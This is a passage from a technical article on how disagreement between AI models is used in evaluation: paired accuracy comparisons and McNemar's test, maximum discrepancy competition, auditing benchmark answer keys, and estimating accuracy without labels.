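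An AI judge's accuracy also depends on what the tester asks it. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, asked a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-20b, which of two answers was more likely to be correct, without giving it the answer key. They combined its choices into a ranking of the models that had written the answers. On four of five benchmarks, this ranking put 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On the fifth, a test of factual questions called SimpleQA, the figure was 20%, compared with 38% when the judge marked each answer separately as right or wrong.

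These results concern rankings built from thousands of choices, and a judge that ranks models well can still often be wrong about individual disputes. In almost 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. Remeli and Hardt found that it favoured answers with repeated text after the final result.

### Why the agreed questions cancel out

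Suppose that in the running example, model A is right on 165 of the 300 questions that exactly one model gets right, and model B is right on the other 135. Neither is right on the other 60 disputed questions. Both are still right on 550 questions, so A now scores 71.5% and B 68.5%.

The 3-point gap can be calculated from the disagreement set alone. For question i, let aᵢ be 1 if A is right and 0 if A is wrong, and define bᵢ in the same way for B. With N questions,

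accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (1/N) Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

On every question in the agreement set, the models give the same answer, so they are both right or both wrong and aᵢ − bᵢ is zero. This holds whatever the right answer is, so nobody needs to know it. On a disputed question, the difference is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if neither is. The sum is therefore the number of disputes that A wins minus the number that B wins:

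accuracy gap = (165 − 135) ÷ 1,000 = 3 percentage points

The 640 questions on which the models agree still count towards N, but they need no labels because the gap would be the same even if both models were wrong on all of them.

A lead of 30 questions could be due to chance. McNemar's test, the standard test for two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same questions, uses only the 300 disputes that one model won. If the models were equally accurate, each of these would be like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then average zero and have a variance of 300, which gives a standard deviation of about 17. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by that variance:

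χ² = (165 − 135)² ÷ (165 + 135) = 900 ÷ 300 = 3.0

Equally accurate models would produce a value at least this large about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test does not establish that A is better. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 points.

Some researchers apply a correction because the counts are whole numbers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which here gives a statistic of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.09. When there are few disputes, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications*, a new method corrects eight of an old method's errors and introduces one. The probability of a split at least that uneven in nine coin tosses is 0.04, but the uncorrected formula gives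 0.02. The choice of test can matter near the threshold. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact one 0.054.

Models with close scores take many more questions to tell apart. In a test like the running example, a tester needs about 2,600 questions, of which about 940 would be disputed, for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point lead. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* describes two models whose scores on a common-sense test differed by one question, although there were 241 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. By the paper's formula, telling them apart would take about 2.4 million questions.

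The less often two models disagree, the fewer labels are needed to compare them. At a disagreement rate of 36%, labelling only the disputed questions reduces the number of labels by a factor of 2.8. If an updated model changes 5% of its predecessor's answers, only one question in twenty needs a label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this to check whether an update has made a model worse. It proves that the number of labels needed falls in proportion to the disagreement rate, and gives a matching lower bound.

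Mistakes in adjudication distort the measured gap between the models. If an adjudicator picks the wrong side at random in 10% of the 300 disputes with one right answer, A's expected lead shrinks from 30 questions to 24. A consistent bias distorts the gap more. If an AI judge has no "both wrong" option and awards B 45 of the 60 questions both models got wrong because it prefers B's style, the count becomes 180 to 180 and A's lead disappears.

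The proof applies to accuracy but not to every other score. F1, a common measure for programs that look for positive cases, is the number of correct positives divided by the average of the numbers of predicted and actual positives. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers that disagree on three of ten items. The first calls all three positive and the second calls them negative, but only one is positive. They agree on the other seven, calling three positive and four negative.

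The second classifier is 10 points more accurate whatever the correct labels for the seven agreed items are, but those labels can change which classifier has the higher F1. Suppose that four of the ten items are positive. If both classifiers are right on all seven agreed items, the second has the higher F1, 0.86 against 0.80. If both are wrong on one positive and one negative agreed item, the first has the higher F1, 0.60 against 0.57. Someone who labelled only the disputed items could not tell which case they were in. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate how far the unknown labels could move each F1 score, so a tester can see whether the ranking is already certain or more labels are needed.

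### Maximum discrepancy competition

With a very large pool of unlabelled questions, even the disputes may be too many to adjudicate. Maximum discrepancy competition selects the inputs on which two models differ most and asks people to judge only those. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, adapted the idea from research on visual perception to compare 11 image classifiers:

1. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs and ran every classifier on all of them.
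2. For each pair of classifiers, they measured how far apart the two predicted labels were in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Two breeds of dog are close together, while a dog and a watermelon are far apart.
3. They kept the 30 photographs with the largest distance for each pair. Both classifiers had to be at least 80% confident, and a limit on repeated labels kept the selection varied.
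4. Five graduate students answered two questions about each photograph: whether it contained the first predicted object, and whether it contained the second.
5. They combined the results of all 55 pairs into one ranking.

The students had 1,650 photographs to label, and the number would have been the same for a pool of a billion. These were the most extreme disagreements between the two classifiers. Exactly one classifier was right in 53.5% of them, and neither was right in 13.6%. Both were right in the remaining 32.9%, usually because the photograph contained two different objects and so had more than one right answer.

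The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the classifiers' ranking on ImageNet, the standard test, but PNASNet-5-Large fell from third place to seventh. VGG16BN and ResNet34, whose ImageNet scores were only 0.05 points apart, finished ninth and eleventh. Wang and colleagues treat such changes as evidence about how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar images. But confident, extreme disagreements are unusual cases, and a classifier that does badly on them may still be better on ordinary photographs.

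For language models, the difficulty is measuring how much two free-text replies differ. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) converted replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looked for the least similar pairs. They compared eight models on 30,000 instructions in each of four areas, from science to coding. For each pair of models, they selected ten instructions per area, penalizing instructions that resembled earlier choices. Without the penalty, four of the ten writing tasks were about poetry. Thirteen volunteers then chose the better reply or declared a tie.

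With 280 comparisons per area, the overall ranking put the top five models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, a public site that relied on far more votes. In a separate test on mathematical reasoning, the method ranked the first five of seven models in the order of their scores on a standard benchmark, while a random selection of instructions ranked the second-best model fifth. These models were easy to rank, since their benchmark scores ranged from 11% to 93%. Dissimilar replies also may not contradict each other, especially in creative writing, where the volunteers tended to prefer longer ones.

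Luo and colleagues applied the method to ten reward models, which score the replies of other models during training. They selected 450 pairs of replies for Claude Sonnet 4 to judge, instead of the 10,000 that a full evaluation would have required. Five repetitions with different prompts gave similar rankings, while rankings from randomly selected pairs varied much more. The method's ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, an established test. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks can overestimate a model's reliability on new material. But a repeatable ranking may not be the right one for ordinary use, and the study can't show which of the two rankings better predicts performance on typical replies.

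### Six models direct two experts

Disagreement can also show where written instructions are unclear. In one study, He and colleagues used it to revise a codebook, the instructions that tell annotators which labels to use and when. Their codebook has 29 labels for things a mathematics tutor may do in a lesson, and annotators give each of the tutor's remarks one label or none. Two experts had written a first version, then spent six months improving it by labelling transcripts and discussing their differences.

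For the experiment, He and colleagues returned to the first version. Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had not seen. The disagreement on each remark was its normalised vote entropy,

D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n

where p is the share of models that chose a given label, n is the number of models, and the sum runs over the chosen labels. With six models, D is 0 if all agree, 0.25 if one differs from the other five, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if all six differ.

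GPT-5.6 Sol then revised the codebook with different kinds of help from the same two experts. In one version, the experts checked and edited its proposed changes. In another, they answered its questions about the disputed cases. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained their choices, without seeing the models' labels. To test each codebook, He and colleagues had the six models use it to label 4,032 other remarks, then compared the models' combined labels with the experts' labels.

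| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

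The ranges cover different ways of using the experts' input. The 300 hours are the experts' own later estimate for the whole project, including labelling the data. When the model made the revision alone, it had access to the disagreements but not to any expert's decision about them, and accuracy did not rise. The disagreements showed which rules were unclear, but the models could not work out which reading the experts intended.

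The experts' explanations helped most on the labels where the models had disagreed most. The weighted F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57 on the ten labels with the highest disagreement, and from 0.66 to 0.73 on the ten with the lowest.

The three hours of work did not replace the six-month project, however, because the experts had already finished that project and their explanations drew on what they had learned from it. They had also written the labels used in the test. The comparison between the last two rows is also uneven, because a model rewrote one codebook for models to use, while the experts had written the other by hand.

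The study also can't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed remarks. None of the codebooks came from experts explaining randomly selected remarks, so explanations of any remarks might have helped almost as much. The study also covered only one project with two experts. The result supports asking experts to decide and explain individual cases, but the benefit of selecting those cases by disagreement still needs a direct test.

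### Using a disagreement set as a test

Once experts have settled a set of disputes between two models, the disputed questions can be kept as a benchmark. They are as informative as the whole test for ranking those two models. Choosing among many models can also take fewer labels. In *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024), carefully selecting which examples to label cut the number of labels needed to find a nearly best model by 57% to 75% on the reported datasets, compared with the best rival method.

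A disagreement set can't provide an absolute score, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, A is right on 46% of the disputed questions and B on 37.5%, although their true accuracies are 71.5% and 68.5%. When a question has only two options, exactly one model is right in each dispute, so the pair's average is always 50%, however good the models are. Luo and colleagues' ten reward models agreed with the judge on 25% to 92% of their disputed pairs, averaging 49.9%. Estimating absolute accuracy also requires a random sample of the agreement set.

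The set goes out of date when either model changes. Suppose an update to A changes its answers to 32 of the 640 questions on which it used to agree with B, creating 32 new disputes that nobody has labelled. A tester who scores the update only on the old 360 questions will miss any errors or improvements among those 32. Adding a twelfth classifier to Wang and colleagues' competition would have required labels for 330 new photographs, 30 for each existing classifier.

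Selecting only the questions on which A and B disagree also distorts comparisons with other models. A third model, C, with 70% accuracy and errors unrelated to those of A and B, would get about 252 of the 360 disputed questions right, or 70%. C would seem far better than A on this set, although A is slightly more accurate overall. This is because the set contains every question that A got wrong and B got right, while C's errors had no influence on the selection.

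Selecting items by disagreement can also favour a model. Philippov and colleagues point out that their reviewers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 had disputed it. Labelling mistakes that GPT-5.5 shared stayed in place, while many that it had avoided were corrected. The revised test may therefore favour language models over other systems. As a check, the team tested model families that were not used in the selection, including one released later, and found that these gained from the corrections too. GPT-5.5's family did not lead on the contested items.

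*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in a dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo. The task is to infer facts about a speaker from a short text, for instance that someone who mentions grandchildren is elderly. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label texts that people had already annotated, then selected about twice as many cases where it disagreed with the old labels as cases where it agreed. Annotators relabelled these cases under clearer guidelines. The relabelled texts then served as a test for Claude and three other models, and Claude scored highest on five of the nine labels.

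Gao and colleagues call this a possible circularity and list three safeguards. The annotators made their first judgements without seeing any model's output. People decided the final labels according to the guidelines, and a senior expert reviewed some of the disputed cases. The test also included several models, so its conclusions do not rest on Claude alone. The researchers still advise readers to treat Claude's scores with caution.

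The first two safeguards protect the labels, but they can't undo the effect of selecting texts where Claude disagreed with the old label. This filled the test with Claude's errors where the old label was right, but may also have added cases Claude had judged correctly where the old label was wrong. The selection could have raised or lowered Claude's score overall, and we can't tell which from the published scores. There is clearer evidence that the test was difficult. No model had an F1 score above 0.44 for recognising child speakers on the selected texts, while scores exceeded 0.7 on the larger collection they came from, although that collection also kept many of the old labels.

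A tester can avoid the circularity by selecting the questions with one group of models and scoring only other models. Models related to the selectors should count as selectors too, since they are likely to make the same errors. If the selectors need scores, the tester can record each question's chance of selection and give more weight to the kinds of question that were less likely to be selected.

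## Using disagreement to check a benchmark's answer key

A benchmark's answer key is usually written by people and can contain mistakes. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the models, the key, or both must be wrong. Most benchmarks are too large for experts to recheck in full, so researchers use these conflicts to choose which entries to check.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of using model disagreement to find wrong labels. They combined the verdicts of four language models, each with four prompts, on whether a text is consistent with its source, using 160 examples from each of four datasets. Wherever the combined verdict differed from the existing label, two experts judged the example without seeing the verdict or the label. Depending on the dataset, the verdict and label differed on 18%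 to 39% of examples, and the label was wrong in 28% to 62% of those cases. This means that at least 6% to 21% of the labels in each dataset were wrong. When the models' combined confidence in a different label exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the existing labels were wrong.

### From saved answers to a corrected key

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. A full audit has five steps, and they carried out the first four:

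1. **Collect every model's answer to every question.** Testing software often saves these already. The eight benchmarks have 48,662 questions.
2. **Set a threshold for flagging.** Berriche and colleagues flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer gave the same answer and the key gave another. This produced 1,140 flags, and on 84 of them the models were unanimous.
3. **Verify the flagged entries against sources.** GPT-5.4 checked 998 of the flags against vulnerability databases, internet standards and similar references. It could find the key right, the key wrong, both wrong, or the evidence insufficient.
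4. **Have people confirm the verdicts.** Two people checked a sample of 50 and confirmed 46. GPT-5.4 had made a mistake on two of the others, and the cited evidence could not settle the last two.
5. **Correct the key and rescore the saved answers.** Questions with no defensible answer should come out of the test.

GPT-5.4 found the key wrong on 254 of the 998 flagged questions (25%), including 16 where the models were also wrong. It found the key sound on 653, and 91 remained uncertain. The 25% is the precision of the flags, meaning the share that caught a real error in the key. It is not the benchmarks' error rate, because nobody checked the unflagged questions.

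One wrong entry in the key gave the length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes. Most models gave the correct length, 52 bytes. Other cases were less clear. For one software flaw, the US vulnerability database held two official severity assessments. The key matched one and the models' answer matched the other. GPT-5.4 counted the key as wrong because the flaw's description supported the models' answer.

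Mistakes in the first step can hide most of the conflicts. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) audited MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. An early version of their software copied answers from the key into the models' results, so it found only 12 unanimous conflicts instead of 134. The corrected software also leaves out unreadable answers instead of counting them as wrong.

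On those 134 questions, 8.9% of the test, every readable answer from three fairly small models was the same option, but the key listed a different one. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates because no person has reviewed them yet. Their caution is justified, because when two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% after the questions were randomly shuffled.

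### How many flags are real

Suppose 3% of an answer key's entries are wrong, and the models jointly contradict 80% of the wrong entries and 6% of the correct ones. In a test of 1,000 questions, 30 entries are wrong and the models flag 24 of them. The other 970 are correct, and the models flag about 58 of those. Only 24 of the 82 flagged entries, or 29%, are actually wrong, even though the models catch most of the errors.

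In general, let w be the share of entries that are wrong, h the share of wrong entries that the models flag, and f the share of sound entries that they flag. Then

precision = wh ÷ (wh + (1 − w)f)

Because sound entries greatly outnumber wrong ones, a small change in f has a large effect on precision. If the models flagged 1% of the sound entries instead of 6%, precision would rise from 29% to 71%. Precision also depends on how many of the key's entries are wrong. If 10% were wrong and f were still 6%, precision would be 60%.

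An h of 80% is plausible for some tests. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) examined a test of which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Models disagreed with 73% to 83% of the human labels that an AI arbitrator had judged wrong.

Two moderately accurate models are a poor choice for checking an answer key. The pair in the running example gives the same wrong answer to 90 of 1,000 questions, so it would flag 90 correct entries even if the key had no errors. If 3% of the key's entries were wrong, only about one in six flagged entries would be an actual error, assuming that the pair is as accurate on those questions as on the rest.

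The number of answer options also affects f. If three models are each 70% accurate and make independent errors, all three will be wrong on 2.7% of questions. On a yes-or-no test, they will always give the same wrong answer, so all of these questions become false flags. With four options and random wrong choices, they will give the same wrong answer on only 0.3% of questions. Real models' errors match more often than that, but the difference between formats remains. Degtiarev and colleagues tried their software on a yes-or-no test and concluded that such tests lie outside its proven range.

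### Item response theory

A simple vote counts every model equally, but a conflict with the key is more suspicious when the best models disagree with it. Item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams, accounts for this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several replies is best, and the other three have factual or mathematical questions. The chance that a model matches the key on a given question is

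P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The value a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong one does. On a four-option question with a floor of 0.25 and a ceiling of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of matching the key.

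Stronger models are normally more likely than weaker ones to match a correct answer key, and usually less likely to match a wrong one. Land and Bikel therefore fitted a curve of match probability against ability twice for each question. The first fit fixed the curve's ceiling at 1, so it could only rise or stay flat, and the second fixed it at 0, so it could only fall or stay flat. They flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

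For example, suppose that 20 of the 50 weaker models match the key, but only 2 of the 50 stronger ones do. The best fit for a curve that cannot fall is a flat line at 22%. Fit is measured by the average logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to each model's result, and values nearer zero are better. The flat line scores −0.53, while a falling curve that passes through 40% for the weaker group and 4% for the stronger one scores −0.42. The falling curve fits better by 0.11, so the question would be flagged for review.

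Of the 874 questions Land and Bikel flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models contradicted the key, came close, with 91.5% on the same measure. Counting all the models equally gave only 73.5%, so most of the benefit came from giving more weight to strong models.

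The method also needs a large panel. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flags were real. With 15 models the figure was 85%, and with seven it was 71%, slightly worse than a simple count of disagreements.

These percentages depend on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each key and then decided whether the key was wrong. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as those models, so some of the errors it confirmed may not be errors. Leaving it out of the panel of 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspicious questions, but this does not rule out a bias common to all the models.

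Land and Bikel checked some questions by hand, including 27 on which every model other than the specialised reward models disagreed with the key. They judged the key wrong on 22 of these and the other 5 to be a matter of taste or presentation. About half of the 27 came from one benchmark's chat questions, where the key ranked a one-sentence reply above a full answer. When the request was for an escargot recipe, the key ranked a summary without quantities above a complete recipe.

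### Why the audits differ

A question that every model misses may also have a faulty answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared 12 models on several medical benchmarks and found 107 questions that all of them missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged 65 of the 107 keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous, but no clinician reviewed the questions.

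| Audit | Models | Reason for a flag | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | 4, with 4 prompts each | Combined verdict differs from the label | Two experts | 28% to 62% wrong |
| Berriche and colleagues | 10 | At least half give the same answer against the key | GPT-5.4 with sources; people checked 50 | 25% wrong, 9% uncertain |
| Land and Bikel | 114 | Stronger models match the key less often | GPT-5.4 with models' arguments | 81% wrong or arguable |
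| Philippov and colleagues | 8 variants of GPT-5.5 | At least six dispute the label | Three lexicographers | 58% changed, 15% removed |
| *From Small to Large* | 12 | All miss the question | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% wrong, outdated or ambiguous |
| Degtiarev and colleagues | 3 | All readable answers match each other against the key | Nobody yet | Unknown |

The results measure different things. Land and Bikel counted questions with no single best answer as successes, while Berriche and colleagues counted only answer keys that a source contradicted. A checker model that weighs other models' arguments is also more likely to side with those models than one that has to find support in an official database.

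But these definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 25% and 81%. Land and Bikel flagged about 37 flawed keys and 9 sound ones per 1,000 questions. Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity audit included one benchmark with 30,000 questions and only 53 flags. Without that benchmark, they flagged at most 14 wrong keys and at least 32 sound ones per 1,000 questions. Their models contradicted sound keys more than three times as often as Land and Bikel's did, and exposed flawed keys less than half as often.

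Both differences have plausible causes. Some cybersecurity tasks require an exact code with eight separate parts, and capable models can easily make the same mistake in one of them. The panel of ten also included several small specialised models whose votes counted as much as GPT-5.4's. Several of Land and Bikel's benchmarks, by contrast, had used mechanical rules to decide which reply was better, which had produced many faulty entries for the models to find. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also achieved high precision using related statistical methods on nine benchmarks, with manual checks confirming up to 84% of its flags.

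### What corrected keys do to scores and rankings

Correcting an answer key usually raises scores, because auditors mostly examine questions that models got wrong. Philippov and colleagues scored the same saved answers on their word-meaning test with three keys: the original, a correction other researchers published in 2022, and their own correction.

| System | Original key | 2022 correction | Lexicographers' correction |
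|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH, a system built for this task, ranked first of 11 systems under the original key and sixth under the latest one. The latest correction changed 211 of 4,861 labels, so it could raise a score by at most 4.3 points. GPT-5.5, whose answers determined which labels were reviewed, gained 3.8 points, not much more than Claude Fable 5 (3.3) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2.8). Under the latest key, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 1.0, so the results do not show which of the three models is best.

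Nahum and colleagues found a similar change in model rankings after correcting labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth among nine models. DeBERTa-v3 had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it may have learned their labelling mistakes.

Questions on which all the models agree don't affect their ranking, so auditing only the questions where they unanimously contradict the key raises their scores without making the ranking more reliable. Finding out which model is better also requires checking the keys of questions on which the models disagree. In *From Small to Large*, the four leading models disagreed on 445 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 considered 60 of those keys, or 13%, to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Those 60 questions can decide a close comparison between the leaders.

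Benchmark builders who keep only the questions that models fail can unintentionally collect wrong answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. According to the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 61% among the 1,892 images whose original labels were contradicted by all 66 classifiers in the main analysis. In terms of the formula above, the classifiers jointly contradicted about 21% of the wrong labels but only 1.7% of the sound ones, without having to agree on an alternative.

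ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of this kind. Its builders kept images that one classifier failed to recognise in any of 324 crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet images with a clear relabelling had no correct label among the accepted answers.

Guo then rescored the ImageNet half of the benchmark in two ways. Lenient scoring accepted either the original label or anything the relabelling had found in the image, which raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepted only what was in the image and left out images with no valid category. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance. It gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had matched a label for something that was not in the image.

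Most audits resemble the lenient version, because they examine only the entries that models contradict. A model whose answer matches a wrong entry keeps its undeserved point. The rise in scores after such an audit therefore probably overstates how much too low the old scores were. Under strict scoring, the models' ranking changed little, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

### Telling a wrong key from a shared error

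When models agree with one another and contradict the key, the key may be wrong or the models may share an error. A reviewer who wrongly trusts the models will replace a correct answer in the key, while one who wrongly trusts the key will leave an incorrect answer in place.

Studies that measure shared errors with an unchecked key can overstate them, because a wrong key can count two correct answers as a shared error. Suppose the key in the running example was faulty, and both models were right on 20 of the 90 questions counted as shared errors. The true number of shared errors would be 70. Each model would be 72% accurate, agreement when both are wrong would be 54% instead of 60%, and the error correlation would be 0.26 instead of 0.29. The disagreement rate would still be 36%.

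If testers trust the models over the answer key, they may replace a correct entry with a popular misconception. Later models then gain a point for giving the misconception instead of the correct answer. Land and Bikel saw how this could happen with GPQA-Diamond, which includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. They treated all its keys as right, yet their method flagged six of 165. On these six questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible option. Some of the six keys may be wrong, since others have found a doubtful entry in this benchmark. But Land and Bikel acknowledge that the models' answers alone cannot show whether a key is wrong or the stronger models share a misconception.

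Adding more models won't settle whether the key is wrong if they all learned the same misconception. The best evidence is a source or calculation that doesn't depend on the models. One MMLU-Pro question is about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curve. The key gives 198.7 metres, but calculating the curve's length gives 209.1, which is also the answer in the older collection the question came from. The error entered when the question was converted to ten options for MMLU-Pro, and it was later copied into another benchmark, JudgeBench.

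It also helps to find out how the wrong answer arose. One school mathematics question says that Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The right answer is 240, but the key gives 150, which is the result if Nancy eats only one apple a day. This explains the error and leaves little doubt that the key is wrong. The models could not have been right either, because 240 was not among the options. When the key is right, a reviewer can often identify what misled the models instead, such as their tendency to avoid "none of the above".

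A tester can check whether the models agree because of the question's format by reordering the options or removing them. If the agreement disappears, it probably came from the format and is weak evidence against the key. If it remains, either the key or the models could still be wrong.

A model that matches many wrong keys may have seen the answer key. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data is not public. Models that have memorised a key also make its errors harder to find, because they repeat those errors.

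AI judges can help check an answer key, but their reliability varies between benchmarks. Guo counted an image as mislabelled when both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged its label to be wrong. On a sample of ImageNet images that classifiers had failed, the two judges caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, which is also built from images that classifiers failed, a person found wrong labels on about 14 of 140 images, and the judges caught only one of them.

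Reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged entries, without knowing which entries the models flagged. This shows whether reviewers tend to side with the models, and it gives an estimate of the errors the models missed. Only 3% of Land and Bikel's unflagged questions were flawed, but there were more than 18,000 of them, so roughly 550 flawed questions went unflagged, compared with about 710 that were flagged. Correcting every flagged entry would still have left about four in ten of the flawed questions in place.

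## Estimating errors when there is no answer key

Without an answer key, agreement and disagreement between models can still help people estimate a model's overall accuracy when deciding whether to use it, and find the answers most likely to be wrong when checking its work. Every method for either task assumes something about how the models' errors are related, and the answers alone are rarely enough to confirm that assumption.

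### Accuracy from the agreement of three models

Suppose that two models answer questions with two options, such as true or false, and that their mistakes are unrelated. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, their agreement rate is then the chance level from the formula for error consistency:

A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

The formula becomes simpler if c stands for 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Doubling A₁₂ and subtracting 1 gives

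2A₁₂ − 1 = 4a₁a₂ − 2a₁ − 2a₂ + 1 = c₁c₂

One equation can't determine two unknowns, so two models are not enough. A third model adds one unknown and two equations. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include model 1, then dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, removes c₂ and c₃:

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of a set of unlabelled questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. That makes c₁ 0.8 and the first model's accuracy 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for models 2 and 3, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

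The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. On two-option questions, models with those accuracies agree exactly as often as models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Choosing the right root therefore requires knowing that at least one of the models does better than guessing.

The estimates are further off when the assumption of unrelated mistakes fails. Suppose the accuracies stay at 90%, 80% and 70%, but each pair of models is wrong together on 25 more questions in 1,000 than independence would predict. Each pair must then also be right together on 25 more, so each agreement rate rises by 0.05. The same calculation now gives about 92%, 84% and 75%, which are all too high.

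That example implies error correlations of only 0.14 to 0.21. If the correlations were 0.38, the average Chen measured on MMLU-Pro, the estimates would be 91%, 90% and 82%. The second model would look almost as good as the first, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

The derivation still works for questions with k options if wrong answers are spread at random, c is redefined as (k × accuracy − 1) ÷ (k − 1), and (kA − 1) ÷ (k − 1) replaces 2A − 1. The two models in the running example agree on 64% of ten-option questions. If a third model agreed with each of them equally often, c² would be (6.4 − 1) ÷ 9 = 0.6, and the estimated accuracy of all three would be about 80%, compared with a true accuracy of 70% for the original pair.

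Three agreement rates can't reveal linked errors, because three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution. A fourth model helps because it gives six agreement rates for only four unknowns. If the errors are independent and A is the agreement rate for a pair, multiplying 2A − 1 for one pair by 2A − 1 for the other gives the same result however the four models are split into pairs. A clear mismatch shows that some errors are linked. But four equally accurate models that all share errors to the same extent will pass the test, and the method will overestimate the accuracy of all four.

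Sampling error also matters, especially when one model is weak and the divisor is small. If models 2 and 3 had agreed on 60% of the questions instead of 62%, the first model's estimated accuracy would have been 94%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone shifts the agreement rate by at least two percentage points about one time in five.

### Latent class models

In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a more general method that handles any number of raters and allows each to make different kinds of mistakes at different rates. It treats the right answer to each question as a hidden (latent) class. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates. It then recalculates the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

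Weighting each model's answer by its accuracy can matter a great deal. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time answers yes, and two models that are right 80% and 70% of the time answer no. The probability of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the correct answer is yes and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is no. A majority vote would choose no, but if yes and no are equally common, the two answers are almost equally likely to be correct.

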